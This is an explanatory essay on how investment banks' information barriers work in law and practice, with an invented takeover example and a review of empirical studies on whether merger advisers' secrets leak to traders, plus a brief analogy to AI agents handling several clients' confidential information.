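# How well information barriers in banks work, and what that implies for AI systems

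## What an information barrier is and why banks have them

An information barrier is a set of rules, access limits and monitoring that keeps confidential information in one unit of an organisation from reaching another. Bankers long called it a Chinese wall, and law firms often call it an ethical wall. It includes locked floors and separate computer systems, but consists mostly of procedures. *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes* (Poser, 1988) describes the wall as a metaphor for a firm's internal rules, sometimes with further rules for checking that staff follow them.

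Investment banks have information barriers because they learn companies' secrets and also trade in those companies' shares. According to Poser, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has encouraged securities firms to build them since the 1960s. Banks are a good place to find out whether barriers work, because a trader who exploits a secret leaves a record of the trade. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, files and messages. They may work for several clients whose secrets must be kept from one another, and a single model may contain information that only some of its users should get.

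### One secret takeover, from first call to announcement

Halden, an invented food company, wants to buy a rival called Orrin. Orrin's shares trade at $20 and Halden will pay $27. Halden's finance director calls the merger advisers at a large bank and asks for a proposal. After that call, the bank has information worth money to anyone who can buy Orrin shares before the news comes out.

The advisers work on the bank's private side, the units that routinely hold clients' secrets. Traders, salespeople and research analysts work on the public side. Halden's plan is material non-public information. Sacks and Blau (2025), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, give the US Supreme Court's test that information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important to an investment decision. It is non-public if it has not reached investors generally. A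 $7 premium easily meets this test. An early conversation that may come to nothing is harder to classify, and mostly the bankers themselves classify it. Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards (2020), in *Protecting Firm and Client Information*, a briefing for compliance staff, call the business units the first and arguably most important line of defence, because nobody else can notice when the bank receives a secret. They add that a client's request for a specific proposal may call for a barrier even if nobody has signed an engagement letter.

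The advisers report the deal to the control room, the compliance unit that records who holds which secret and monitors trading in the companies concerned. The control room adds Orrin and Halden to the watch list, which some firms call the grey list. Traders cannot see this list, so they go on buying and selling Orrin as before while compliance staff review the trades. The bank does tell its staff about the restricted list, which names securities that the bank will not trade for itself or advise customers on. If the bank put Orrin on the restricted list the day after Halden's call, every trader could guess that something was going on, and that would be a leak too. A leak is any passage of protected information across the barrier, whether somebody tells the secret, finds it in an open folder or infers it from a signal that the rules permit. The bank therefore starts with the watch list and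 adds Orrin to the restricted list later, usually around the announcement.

Only named members of the deal team can open the deal's files. The law firm Proskauer, in its summary of a 2012 SEC staff report on 19 brokerage firms, lists other measures that the staff thought effective, such as bans on remote log-in and on copying files to removable storage. But the control room also has the confidential information by design, and the IT, operations and credit departments often get it while supporting the deal.

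Three weeks in, the advisers need to know whether investors will buy the $2 billion of new shares that Halden must sell to pay for Orrin. A trader on the equities desk would know, but the advisers can't ask her until compliance has approved the contact. A supervisor then brings her in, and the control room records her name and the time. Bankers call this a wall crossing. She may not deal in either company until the takeover is announced or abandoned. But she returns to her desk knowing about the plan, so the bank depends on her restraint and on someone checking her trades. Some of the firms in the 2012 report did no focused review of trading after wall crossings.

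Some people sit above the wall, meaning they may see information from both sides and never need to cross. Senior executives are the usual example, and risk managers often belong there too, which makes them a possible channel for leaks. The head of the investment bank may hear about Halden's bid in the morning and review the trading desk's results in the afternoon. This is awkward but hard to avoid. Poser pointed out that isolating information within one department conflicts with managerial responsibility, because managers need access to that information to supervise the department's work.

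Until the announcement, compliance staff monitor trading in Orrin by the bank's own desks, employees, customers and affiliates (firms under the same ownership, such as the bank's fund manager). They watch options and credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) as well as shares, because people can also use these to profit from confidential information. According to Proskauer's summary, some firms look for accounts that have never traded the stock before, are newly opened, trade in several companies on the watch list, or have a large share of their money in a single watched company.

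Halden announces its bid and Orrin's shares jump to $26. Compliance staff review the preceding weeks and find that a trader who makes markets in food companies, and who never crossed the wall, let his holding of Orrin grow by 200,000 shares nine days before the news. The gain is about $1.2 million. He says he expected mergers in the sector. He had no access to the deal files. He may have guessed well, or an adviser may have accidentally mentioned the deal in the lift, and the bank's records are consistent with both explanations.

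### What the barrier does in law

Without a barrier, the trader's honesty would hardly matter, because agency law (the rules about people who act on behalf of others) attributes what an employee knows to the employer. Once the merger advisers know about Halden's bid, the law treats the bank as knowing too, so any desk that buys Orrin is buying for a firm with inside information. A large bank advises or lends to so many companies that, without barriers, it would have to stop trading in much of the market.

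The bank's duties to its customers make the problem worse. Suppose a retail customer asks her broker at the same bank whether to sell her Orrin shares at $20. The bank has a duty to tell her the material information it has, but it also has a duty to keep Halden's information confidential. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, calls these duties incompatible, because a firm that honours one breaks the other. If it tips off the customer, it may also break the insider-trading rules. In *Black v. Shearson Hammill*, a California court refused to excuse a broker in this position, saying he should have avoided the conflict in advance. An information barrier offers a way to avoid the conflict by dividing the bank, for legal purposes, into several firms. The broker then owes his customer only what people in the brokerage unit know, which includes nothing about Halden.

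In the United States, the barrier is both a duty and a defence. The duty dates from the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988, which Congress passed after a run of insider-trading scandals. The Act added Section 15(f), renumbered 15(g) in 2010, to the Securities Exchange Act. This section requires every registered broker or dealer to write, keep up to date and enforce policies, suited to its business, that are "reasonably designed" to stop the firm and its staff from misusing material non-public information. The 1988 Act also put an almost identical duty on investment advisers, in Section 204A of the Advisers Act. Together, the two provisions cover a bank's trading arm and its fund manager.

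Neither provision specifies how to design a barrier. Both give the SEC the power to require specific policies, but in a 1990 report it instead described common practice and left the details to the industry's self-regulatory bodies, which issued minimum standards in 1991. The US General Accounting Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, judged those standards clear enough for firms to follow and inspectors to apply, in *Securities Markets* (1991).

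A firm can break the duty without any insider trading. Sacks and Blau cite Chanin Capital, which the SEC charged in 2008 over inadequate procedures without identifying any improper trades. When an employee does trade on inside information, the firm can face a further penalty under the U.S. Code if it knowingly or recklessly failed to maintain the required policies and that failure contributed to the violation.

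The defence is in Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000. A firm that traded while part of it held a secret can escape liability by showing that the person who made the investment decision did not know the secret, and that the firm had reasonable policies to keep such secrets out of its investment decisions. The defence of the bank in the example depends on what the food-company trader knew.

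European law has a similar defence in Article 9 of the *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation. Under Article 9, a firm's possession of inside information is not enough to establish that the firm used it, provided that two conditions hold. The firm must have "adequate and effective internal arrangements" which ensure that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced the decision had the information. The firm must also not have encouraged or induced the person who decided to trade. Because the first condition covers influence, the European test is stricter on its face than Rule 10b5-1, and a firm could lose the protection if an executive above the wall steers the trading desk. A regulator can also set the protection aside by establishing an illegitimate reason for the trade.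 Article 9 gives firms a reason to have an effective barrier but does not itself require one.

### Why the secrets and the trading desk share a roof

The simplest barrier is to put the two businesses in separate companies, and for much of the twentieth century American law required something close to that for lending. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 forced banks to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* (Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, 2018) traces the act to Ferdinand Pecora's US Senate hearings, which revealed that National City Bank had packaged failed loans as securities and sold them to unknowing investors. Congress did not want a lender, which sees a borrower's accounts before the market does, to sell that borrower's securities as well.

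American securities firms could always both advise on mergers and trade shares, because Glass-Steagall did not separate the two, so they had barriers decades before 1999. Regulators and courts gradually weakened the Act, and in 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed most of what remained, allowing commercial banks, securities firms and insurers to belong to one group. A single group could now lend to Orrin, advise Halden and trade the shares of both. Poser had already listed sixteen conflicts of interest in such a conglomerate, including one in which a bank finances the target of a hostile takeover while its own advisers work for the raider.

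Britain went through the same change more quickly. On 27 October 1986, the day of the "Big Bang", the London Stock Exchange for the first time let its member firms act both as brokers for customers and as dealers for themselves. Within two weeks, Parliament passed the Financial Services Act, which relied on the Chinese wall, an idea borrowed from the United States, to deal with the new conflicts of interest. British rules let firms use the wall as a defence against many kinds of customer complaint, whereas American firms could then use it only under one rule about trading during takeover bids.

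After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States partly returned to separation. The Volcker Rule, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, bars banks from short-term proprietary trading, which is trading with their own money for their own profit. Its main purpose was financial stability, but it also removes a strong motive for exploiting clients' secrets, because a bank trading for itself keeps the whole gain. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman it is named after, doubted that barriers could stay "impermeable against the pressures to seek maximum profit". Europe's Market Abuse Regulation has no such ban. A European bank may trade Orrin for its own profit while it advises Halden, if its arrangements meet the conditions of Article 9.

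The Volcker Rule, the American rule that came out of distrust of information barriers, still partly relies on them. It does not cover trading on behalf of clients, long-term investment by the bank itself, or private equity firms without a commercial bank. It also exempts market-making, so the food-company trader's job would still be allowed. The exemptions do not apply when a trade creates a material conflict of interest with a client, but the regulators' detailed rules let banks cite their information barriers as proof that no such conflict exists, unless the bank knows or should know otherwise.

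### On paper, in practice and in court

An inspector can easily check whether a bank has a barrier on paper by reading the policies, asking for the watch list and looking at who has key cards. Checking whether the barrier stops information requires finding out what people learned, which the policies don't show. Courts and regulators decide whether the barrier protects the bank from liability, and they may do so without finding out what anybody learned.

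A lawsuit over JP Morgan's dealings with Sigma Finance, an investment company that collapsed, shows how different these questions can be. JP Morgan had put its asset-management clients' money into Sigma while it also had its own money there. When Sigma became insolvent, the clients lost their investments and the bank, by Tuch's account, made $1.9 billion. The clients sued, but a federal court in New York held that the bank had not breached its duty to avoid conflicts of interest, because the barrier had kept the two sets of decisions independent. The court also thought it relevant that Congress had approved financial conglomerates in 1999, and it warned that a contrary ruling could eventually break them up. The bank had predicted internally that Sigma would fail, but the court considered this a problem only if the asset managers had known of the prediction. It left that question for trial,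 and the case settled before then.

Tuch argues from cases like this that courts and regulators give barriers more credit than they deserve. They let a barrier resolve a bank's conflicting duties, but he cites trading studies in which banks appear to have profited from the secrets of merger clients and borrowers, which suggests that information still gets through. He also asks why the leaks persist when clients have good reason to object. Part of his answer is that clients do not bear all the harm. If the bank's buying pushes up Orrin's price, Halden pays more, but other investors also lose when they trade against a better-informed bank, and they have no contract with it to cancel. Some clients are also inexperienced, since a company may make only one big acquisition in a decade.

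Most of Tuch's answer is that leaks are hard to prove. A spoken tip leaves no trace, and the only witnesses are usually the people who would be in trouble. Even a very well-timed trade has innocent explanations. In early 2007 the telephone company Verizon hired JP Morgan to advise on buying Rural Cellular, in which the bank then owned no stock. While its advisers worked on the secret deal, its traders began buying Rural Cellular's shares, which rose 34 per cent when Verizon announced the takeover in July. When reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the purchase, the bank pointed to its information barriers. Regulators claimed to be investigating but had taken no public action by the time Tuch wrote. One purchase like this is poor evidence of a leak, since the reporters were looking for suspicious trades and a bank that trades in thousands of companies will sometimes be lucky.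 But it shows how a bank can use its barriers as a defence once someone suspects a leak. The SEC and the industry's own regulator do inspect barriers, but according to Tuch they have concentrated on policies and procedures and have not checked trading records to see whether the barriers worked.

A fair objection is that, as the rules are worded, a barrier that leaks protects nobody. A bank has no defence under Rule 10b5-1 if its trader knew the secret, and Article 9 requires effective arrangements. The clients in the Sigma case had not alleged a leak, so the court did not have to decide how much protection a leaking barrier gives. McVea (1993), in *Financial Conglomerates and the Chinese Wall*, argued that an effective wall will usually be enough to absolve a firm. Tuch's complaint is compatible with that, because the problem he describes is that a bank can claim its wall is effective and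 an outsider can almost never disprove it. Poser objected to legal reliance on barriers in 1988 for much the same reason. He thought the evidence that they worked was too thin to support a defence, though he accepted that they did some good.

Tuch would keep the defence but have banks publish their returns on shares in companies about which they held secrets, alongside their returns on everything else. Regulators would fine any bank that could not explain a suspicious gap between the two. He admitted that the method works only over many deals. It might show that a bank's barrier had leaked over a year, but it could not show Halden whether the 200,000 Orrin shares came from a tip or a good guess.

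## How a leak can be inferred from trading records

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that JP Morgan had bought shares in Rural Cellular while its own advisers were helping Verizon to buy the company. The dates in the story, which appears in the University of Texas at Austin's *Law professor in Wall Street Journal* (2008), look bad for the bank. Two of its investment arms began buying in the spring of 2007 and reported a combined stake of 2.4 per cent at the end of June. Verizon and Rural Cellular had been negotiating since at least early May. On 30 July Verizon Wireless (2007), Verizon's joint venture with Vodafone, announced that it would pay $45 a share. Rural Cellular's share price then rose 34 per cent, a gain of roughly $4 million on a stake of that size.

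Either a leak or a good guess would explain all of this. Larger phone companies had been buying smaller ones for some time, and at least one outsider had picked out Rural Cellular. The blogger behind Urge to Merge's *Hit #175 (Rural Cellular)* (2007), a post on a personal investment blog, recalled naming the company in earlier posts about takeovers and reported a gain of 733 per cent on shares bought more than two years before.

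JP Morgan attributed the purchase to chance. The Journal found dozens of similar purchases by most of the big investment banks, but that count doesn't show how many would have happened anyway. The academic study that had caught the regulators' interest provided a baseline. According to *Is Wall Street Trading Ahead of Deals They Are Advising?* (2008), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, the study covered more than 1,600 American mergers. Large banks that were lead advisers to the buyer built up stakes in the target during the preceding quarter just over 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for banks without that role. JP Morgan might therefore have bought into Rural Cellular even if it had played no part in the deal.

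Even the 34 per cent is less impressive than it looks. *Verizon posts higher net income*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the shares had reached $46.34 in early July on takeover speculation. They then fell below $32 just before the announcement. The offer was 41 per cent above the last closing price but only 16 per cent above the average of the last ten trading days. Anyone who bought at the July peak and held lost money, even if they had been tipped off.

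In the same month as the Journal's story, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, asked firms for organisation charts, written procedures and other material in its *Targeted Examination Letter on Information Barriers* (2008). Charts and procedures could not have shown whether information had leaked.

### Comparing connected and unconnected traders

Researchers learn more by testing whether a bank's traders buy before the bank's own deals more often than similar traders with no link to those deals. They start with a few hundred events that moved a share price abruptly, such as takeover announcements. For each event, they identify the connected traders, who work at the same bank as somebody who knew, and a comparison group of similar traders without that connection. They then record who bought during a fixed window before the announcement, perhaps two weeks or a quarter. If the information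 barrier held, the two groups should do about equally well, since both can be lucky and both can read the news.

The choice of event matters because companies publish the dates of their earnings announcements in advance, so a skilled analyst can prepare for them. In *Know Your Customer*, a study of German banks that trade in the shares of companies they lend to, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) therefore concentrate on news that arrives without notice, such as profit warnings and special dividends. They include only news that moved the share price by more than 2 per cent relative to the market. They reason that expertise should help least, and a secret most, when the news surprises everybody. Takeovers have no published date either, but many people may still see one coming, as Rural Cellular shows.

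### Removing the innocent explanations

Expertise is the hardest of these to rule out, because banks tend to win clients in industries they already understand. A bank that advises on many food mergers probably has good food traders too. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, explains his choice of the returns he wants banks to publish. If a bank's traders are generally good, they should also do well on everything else they trade. If the companies themselves are unusual, comparable banks should do well on the same shares. And if the traders understand these particular companies, they should do well on them even when the bank holds no secrets about them.

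Haselmann and colleagues rely heavily on this comparison over time. A bank learns about a borrower before making the loan and keeps some of that knowledge after the loan ends, but the borrower then stops sending confidential reports. Expertise therefore can't easily explain an advantage that lasts exactly as long as the loan. The method works better for loans, which often last for years, than for merger advice, which may be over in months and leave few trades to compare.

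They also use events that involve two companies, only one of which is a client. In the invented takeover, the bank advises Halden and has no dealings with Orrin. If its traders are good at trading Orrin's shares, they should also do well before Orrin's profit warnings and product launches. If they do well only before Halden's bid, a tip seems more likely than skill.

Public rumour is easier to deal with because it reaches everybody. If Orrin's shares climb on gossip, outside funds will buy too, and the researcher can subtract their purchases. This works only if the outside funds are the sort that would act on gossip. Fich, Lantushenko and Sialm, in *Institutional Trading Around M&A Announcements*, found that hedge funds raised their holdings of future targets by 7.2 per cent in the quarter before the announcement, while mutual funds cut theirs by 3.0 per cent. A researcher who compared one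 bank's hedge funds with outside mutual funds could therefore find a gap of about 10 percentage points even if the bank had leaked nothing.

A shared data source can also produce a suspicious pattern. Suppose the bank's advisers and its fund managers both subscribe to a service that ranks companies by how likely they are to attract a bid. The advisers use the ranking to decide which buyers to approach, and the managers use it to pick shares. The funds will then tend to buy ahead of the bank's deals even without a leak. A researcher can test for this by comparing the bank's funds with outside funds that subscribe to the same service. If there are too few outside subscribers, the researcher can look at targets that the service ranked just as highly but that a rival bank worked on. If the bank's funds bought those just as often, the ranking probably explains their purchases.

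The bank and its fund may also have been trading with each other. Suppose a customer wants to sell 300,000 Orrin shares quickly. The bank's market-maker buys them and sells half to the bank's own fund, because that is the easiest buyer to reach. The fund's records then show a large purchase shortly before the bid that no outside fund had the chance to make. The researcher should therefore exclude every trade between the fund and the bank. Reports of total holdings can't be used for this because they don't name the seller, but the German supervisory records that Haselmann and colleagues used can identify the counterparty to a trade.

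### A worked example

A hypothetical bank has advised on 300 takeovers. In 66 of them, or 22 per cent, its affiliated funds bought shares in the target during the month before the announcement. Outside funds, which a researcher has matched to the affiliated ones by type and size, did so in 45, or 15 per cent. The difference is 7 percentage points, or 21 deals.

Two groups of honest funds would rarely match exactly, so the question is how large a gap luck can produce. A rough answer treats every deal as a separate draw. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would bounce around from sample to sample, is then

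√(0.22 × 0.78 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The usual margin of error is about twice that, 6.2 points either way. So the true gap could plausibly be anything from 1 point to 13, which is 2 deals to 40. If there were no true gap, luck would produce one at least this large, in one direction or the other, about once in 37 tries.

This passes the conventional test, though not by much, and the test assumes that the deals are independent, which they probably aren't. A fund manager who thinks food companies are cheap might buy eight future targets in a year because of that one opinion. If the 300 deals carry only as much information as 150 independent ones, the margin of error widens to nearly 9 points and luck becomes a reasonable explanation again. On the other hand, both groups face the same deals, and if they tend to buy the same targets, the margin narrows a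 little. The number of banks the researcher tested also matters, because about one in 40 honest banks should show a gap this large by chance. Experts could dispute all of these points, and Tuch lists "statistical dueling" between experts among the drawbacks of his proposal.

If the gap survives all these checks, it would be good evidence that the funds had an advantage in their own bank's deals that outside funds lacked, and a leak would be the most likely source if the researcher has dealt with the innocent explanations. But the gap would not identify which deals make up the excess of 21. The outside funds' record suggests that the affiliated funds would have bought before about 45 of the 66 deals anyway, so the odds are about two to one that a deal picked at random from the 66 was innocent. The count of purchases also doesn't show how much money anybody made.

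The same calculation applies to the study behind the Journal's story. Even if leaks accounted for the whole difference between 19 and 10.5 per cent, any one purchase by an adviser would still be slightly more likely to be innocent than not. Andrei Simonov, one of the study's three co-authors, told the Journal that the data did not prove wrongdoing, but that trading on inside information was "the most probable explanation". That is a reasonable view of the overall pattern, but JP Morgan may still have bought Rural Cellular by chance.

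### Why finding nothing can mislead

If the outside funds had also bought before 66 deals, that would not have ruled out a leak, because there are several ways for a real leak to produce no gap. The bank would no doubt cite the result in its defense, and it might be justified in doing so.

The simplest explanation is that there were too few deals. With 60 deals instead of 300, the margin of error is about 14 points, and a researcher would detect a true gap of 7 points only about one time in six. With 300 deals she would detect it three times in five, and she would need about 480 to detect it four times in five. Researchers therefore tend to pool deals from many banks, which makes it harder to say which of them leaked. Tuch notes in *Financial conglomerates and information barriers* that the evidence in the Journal's story could not show a failure at any particular firm.

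The records may also be too coarse to reveal a leak. The study of 1,600 mergers used filings in which large American investors report their shareholdings at the end of each quarter. A fund that buys Orrin shares in April and sells them in early June, the day after the bid, has none in either its March or its June filing. JP Morgan's stake in Rural Cellular was visible because the bank still held it on 30 June. If the announcement had come on 20 June and the bank had sold at once, the June filing would not have shown the stake.

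Quarterly filings also leave out some options. A trader with a tip can buy call options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, without appearing as a shareholder. Critics of the merger study argued that a bank's visible stake might not be a bet on the takeover, because the bank might also hold unreported options that cancel it out. Simonov and his co-authors thought that counting the missing holdings was unlikely to remove the difference between advisers and other banks. A trader can also avoid the target and buy stock in another company whose shares are likely to rise on the news.

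People who knowingly break the rules presumably try to avoid notice. Haselmann and colleagues found that German banks built up profitable positions in their borrowers' shares through many small trades. The pattern disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10 per cent. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that the German regulator disclosed involved moves of that size. A researcher who looked only at large trades before very large news would have found no evidence against these banks. In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) used records of trades by broker and found little evidence that investment banks' clients exploited their connections. The researchers took this to mean that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others could trace. The information may still have reached the clients.

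The comparison group can also distort the result. Bittner, Fecht and colleagues report in *Information Transmission between Banks and the Market for Corporate Control* that banks with closer ties to a target's adviser buy more of the target's shares before the announcement. If one of those banks is among the supposedly unconnected traders, the researcher will treat its purchases as luck and subtract them. The bank's own precautions can hide a leak too. Suppose the control room stops the affiliated funds from buying before 15 deals where they would otherwise have bought, and tips lead them to buy before 15 others. The number of deals they bought ahead of is then the same as it would have been with no restrictions and no tips.

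A null result is substantial evidence against a leak when the researcher has every trade, including options, and enough events that a worryingly large gap would probably have been detected.

### Why the gain does not reveal the route

Even a clear gap does not show how the information reached the trader. In the Rural Cellular deal, other firms besides JP Morgan knew. Verizon Wireless also had a law firm, and Rural Cellular had the investment bank Bear Stearns, a second financial adviser and its own lawyers. If JP Morgan's traders did have a tip, it could have come from any of these, and the bank's own barrier may have worked. This matters less over many deals, because outside sources should tip outside funds about as often as they tip the bank's traders.

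Information could still reach traders by many routes inside the bank, some of which involve no tip. Risk managers, who sit above the wall, add up the bank's exposure to each company across lending and trading. Haselmann and colleagues point out that the trading limits these managers then set could carry information even if the managers never mention it. Suppose a trading desk has bet that Orrin's shares will fall, and the risk managers know from the private side that a bid is coming. If they cut the desk's limit for Orrin, the desk must buy shares back, and so avoids a large loss when the bid arrives. The trades would look the same if an adviser had tipped off the desk. In the German data, banks were more likely to close positions that would have lost money on a borrower's coming news, but Haselmann and colleagues accept that direct tips could also explain this.

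To fix a leak, a bank needs to know which route the information took, because training advisers to keep quiet does nothing about trading limits. To find out, someone has to compare the dates of the trades with file-access logs, the control room's list of wall crossings and the history of limit changes, though none of these records will include informal conversations.

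## Did merger advisers' secrets reach traders?

Finance researchers disagree about whether merger advisers' secrets reach traders, and the study behind the Journal's story supports the view that they do. *Do Investment Banks Advising on M&A Deals Misuse Confidential Information?* (Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov, 2008) summarises that study, which covers American mergers between 1984 and 2003. The researchers checked whether banks advising the buyer held shares in the target when the deal became public. An investor who copied the advisers' positions and bet against those of the other banks would have earned 1.40 per cent a month after adjusting for risk, or about 18 per cent a year.

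All large banks employ good traders, so this comparison rules out general skill as the explanation. It doesn't show that the tip came before the bank bought its stake. A company had a 6.1 per cent chance of becoming a target if a buyer's adviser owned shares in it, against 4.2 per cent across the sample. Advance knowledge would produce this gap, but so would banks suggesting companies because they already owned shares in them, as when a bank holding Orrin shares suggests Orrin to Halden. In that case the information went from the traders to the advisers, which is also a leak, but in the opposite direction from the one the Journal had in mind.

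Buyers also paid more when their adviser held shares in the target. The average premium, the amount by which the offer exceeds the earlier share price, was 36.5 per cent in those deals and 30.6 per cent in the others. The three economists concluded that advisers had influenced the deals to raise the value of their own holdings, at their clients' expense. This is the most serious charge in the literature and the least well supported. A bank that knew about deals in advance would prefer to buy shares in the targets with the highest premiums, so its stakes could coincide with high premiums without causing them. The published paper, *Investment Banks as Insiders and the Market for Corporate Control* (Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov, 2009), explains the stakes more simply, as purchases by advisers who knew about the deal and expected the price to rise.

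### The advising bank's own mutual funds

Tim Mooney, a finance professor at Thomas Jefferson University, studied banks that advised merger targets. According to Newswise, which distributes press releases, he matched 3,846 mergers with 10,803 mutual funds and identified which funds belonged to which advising banks. Before a merger was announced, the funds bought shares in more than 22 per cent of the targets that their own bank was advising, compared with 2 per cent of the other targets.

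This gap probably overstates the effect of leaks. Large companies tend to hire large banks, and most mutual funds buy shares in large companies, so a bank's funds would often buy its clients' shares even if nobody talked. The choice of comparison funds matters too. Fich and colleagues found that mutual funds as a group tend to sell shares in future targets, which makes buying by an adviser's funds look unusual. But *Institutional Trading around M&A Announcements* (2019), a summary of the same research, adds that more actively managed funds cut their holdings less. A bank with unusually active funds would therefore look somewhat suspicious next to the average fund, even if nothing had leaked.

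Thomas Jefferson University's *Do Big Banks Skirt M&A Laws?* reports that Mooney also found the advisers' funds were more likely to sell out of a target that was about to withdraw from its merger, before the withdrawal became public. This is harder to explain away, because owning many large companies would not help a fund do it. Mooney said it is difficult to show a causal link between a target hiring a bank and that bank's funds buying its shares, but he thought the data pointed to knowledge passing from the bankers to the fund managers.

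### The adviser's clients

A bank can also leak merger secrets to its customers. Most large merger advisers run brokerages that trade on behalf of outside funds, and a tip is one way to keep a valuable customer.

Griffin and colleagues, the main sceptics in this dispute, looked for such tips in trades that went through the adviser's own brokerage and found little sign of them. They also found little sign of tips to clients of banks that had lent to a company or were managing its share offerings.

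This test can miss a fund that has a tip but places its order through another broker. Tang (2011) raises this objection in an essay written with Narasimhan Jegadeesh, part of the doctoral thesis *Connections, Insider Information and Institutional Trades*. They used records from a consulting firm that helps institutions track their trading costs. The records identify each fund by a code and show its trades through every broker it uses. The study covers 2,316 American takeover offers from 1998 to 2008 and trades by 898 institutions.

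As a group, the funds were slight net sellers of targets in the month before the news, and their trades made no significant profit. Tang and Jegadeesh then separated out the funds that had the target's adviser among their main brokers. They ranked each fund's brokers by the volume they had handled over the previous year and counted the top tenth as its main brokers. In the month before the announcement, trades by these funds returned 3.27 per cent, measured up to two days after the news, while trades by the other funds returned −0.04 per cent.

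A return of 3.27 per cent is small compared with the roughly 21 per cent that a fund buying only targets would have made on the announcement. If every purchase gained 21 per cent and every sale gave up as much, only about 58 per cent of these funds' trades were purchases. That is consistent with the funds receiving a few tips and otherwise trading as usual.

In the last week before the announcement, the funds closest to the target's adviser were mostly selling, which fits badly with the idea that the adviser's secrets reached them. Tang and Jegadeesh suggest that the share price had sometimes already risen close to the offer, so these funds were taking their profits early. This is plausible, but it may be an explanation they came up with after seeing the result.

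Tang and Jegadeesh also found some funds that bought future targets profitably without any apparent help from advisers. These funds bought more targets than chance would predict in one year and again in the next, and were no more likely than other funds to use the target's adviser as a main broker. Tang and Jegadeesh put this down to skill at gathering information privately. So a fund that regularly buys ahead of takeovers does not necessarily have a source at the advising bank.

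Tang and Jegadeesh had the better test for tips to clients because they could follow a client's trades across brokers. Their result is compatible with that of Griffin and colleagues, because a fund that feared being traced would not place its order with the bank that had tipped it off.

### Whether options settle the dispute

*Informed Trading by Advisor Banks* (Lowry, Rossi and Zhu, 2019) proposed another explanation for the mixed results. It argued that earlier researchers had looked at shares, when a bank with a secret would rather use options. It found that advising banks traded in their clients' options before mergers, but found no similar trading in the clients' shares.

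A trader who knew about the bid for Orrin could make far more from options than from shares. Suppose Orrin's shares trade at $20 and a call option to buy one at $22 costs 30 cents. With $3,000, she can buy 150 shares, which gain $900 when the bid lifts the price to $26. The same $3,000 buys options on 10,000 shares, which gain $37,000. Buying options also moves the share price less, and options mostly don't appear in the quarterly filings.

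The options evidence only partly reconciles the two camps. A search of share records could miss a bank that was trading on its secrets through options. But the studies that reported leaks found them in share trading. If advisers had moved their informed trading into options, Mooney should not have found their mutual funds buying the targets' stock. Options also can't explain why funds close to the target's adviser made money on shares while other funds didn't. In addition, Lowry and colleagues studied the banks' own positions, whereas Griffin and colleagues studied the banks' customers, who might well trade differently from the banks.

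*Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017) describes a 2016 draft by Lowry and colleagues, in which the connected desks took unusual positions in call options on the target between one and seven quarters before the announcement. The timing is also puzzling, because few bids exist even as an idea seven quarters (21 months) ahead. Desks that bought so early may have known that a client was open to a sale, or may just have understood the company well.

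Early trading in options also has many sources besides banks. Augustin and colleagues examined 1,859 American takeovers between 1996 and 2012 and found abnormal option volume in the 30 days before 467 of them, about a quarter. Their test would flag about 93 deals by chance. For roughly half of the 467, they found a possible explanation in public information, such as news reports, share price movements or activist investors' filings. In the other 236 deals, the trader could have been a lawyer, an executive's relative or anyone else who had heard about the deal. Regulators had brought insider-trading cases over 24 of these. Unusual trading in Orrin's options would therefore be weak evidence against Halden's bank in particular.

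### Tips from one bank to another

The most informative study is *Strategic Communication Among Banks* (Bittner, Fecht and colleagues, 2024). It matched the trades that 37 banks made for their own profit between 2010 and 2016 with 3,052 takeovers in 53 countries, leaving out any bank that advised on the deal in question. The trading data came from the reports that German banks must file with their regulator for every securities trade.

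Bittner and colleagues measured how close a trading bank was to an adviser by how often the two took part in the same syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to a company together. If an adviser took part in 100 syndicated loans in the year before a deal and the trading bank joined 15 of them, the measure is 15 per cent. The average was 5 per cent. They treat frequent joint lending as a sign that two banks know and talk to each other, and don't assume that loan officers passed on the secrets. They got similar results when they measured closeness by short-term loans between the banks instead.

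Bittner and colleagues compared banks trading the same target's stock on the same day. They asked whether banks closer to an adviser bought more of it than the others, after allowing for how much each bank was buying overall that day. They then checked whether the difference was larger in the 30 days before the announcement than in the 30 days after it. Comparing banks in this way accounts for most rumours, since they reach every bank.

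Banks closer to the target's adviser bought more of the target's stock. A bank one standard deviation closer, or about 10 more joint loans in every 100, bought an estimated 54 per cent more. It was also 2.6 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer on a given day. The second figure is easier to interpret, and it is small, since banks were net buyers about half the time anyway. The extra buying began about three weeks before the news. The effect appeared in cash bids, which tend to raise the target's price most, but not in bids paid in shares.

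Closeness to the buyer's adviser had no such effect. The first estimate was inconclusive, because it was more than half as large as the one for the target's adviser but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Bittner and colleagues included both connections in one calculation, the effect of the target's adviser grew slightly and that of the buyer's adviser fell below zero. Connected banks also did not buy the buyer's shares in advance. Informed traders would have had little reason to, because those shares rose by only about 1 per cent on the news, while the targets' rose by 20 per cent.

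Two common innocent explanations fit the evidence poorly. Banks that specialised in the target's industry did buy more of its shares, but this tendency was no stronger just before a takeover, and the main result held after allowing for industry knowledge. A permanent tie between two banks, such as one making markets for the other, can't explain the result either. Bittner and colleagues compared the same pair of banks at different times and found that the trading bank bought more when the two were lending together more.

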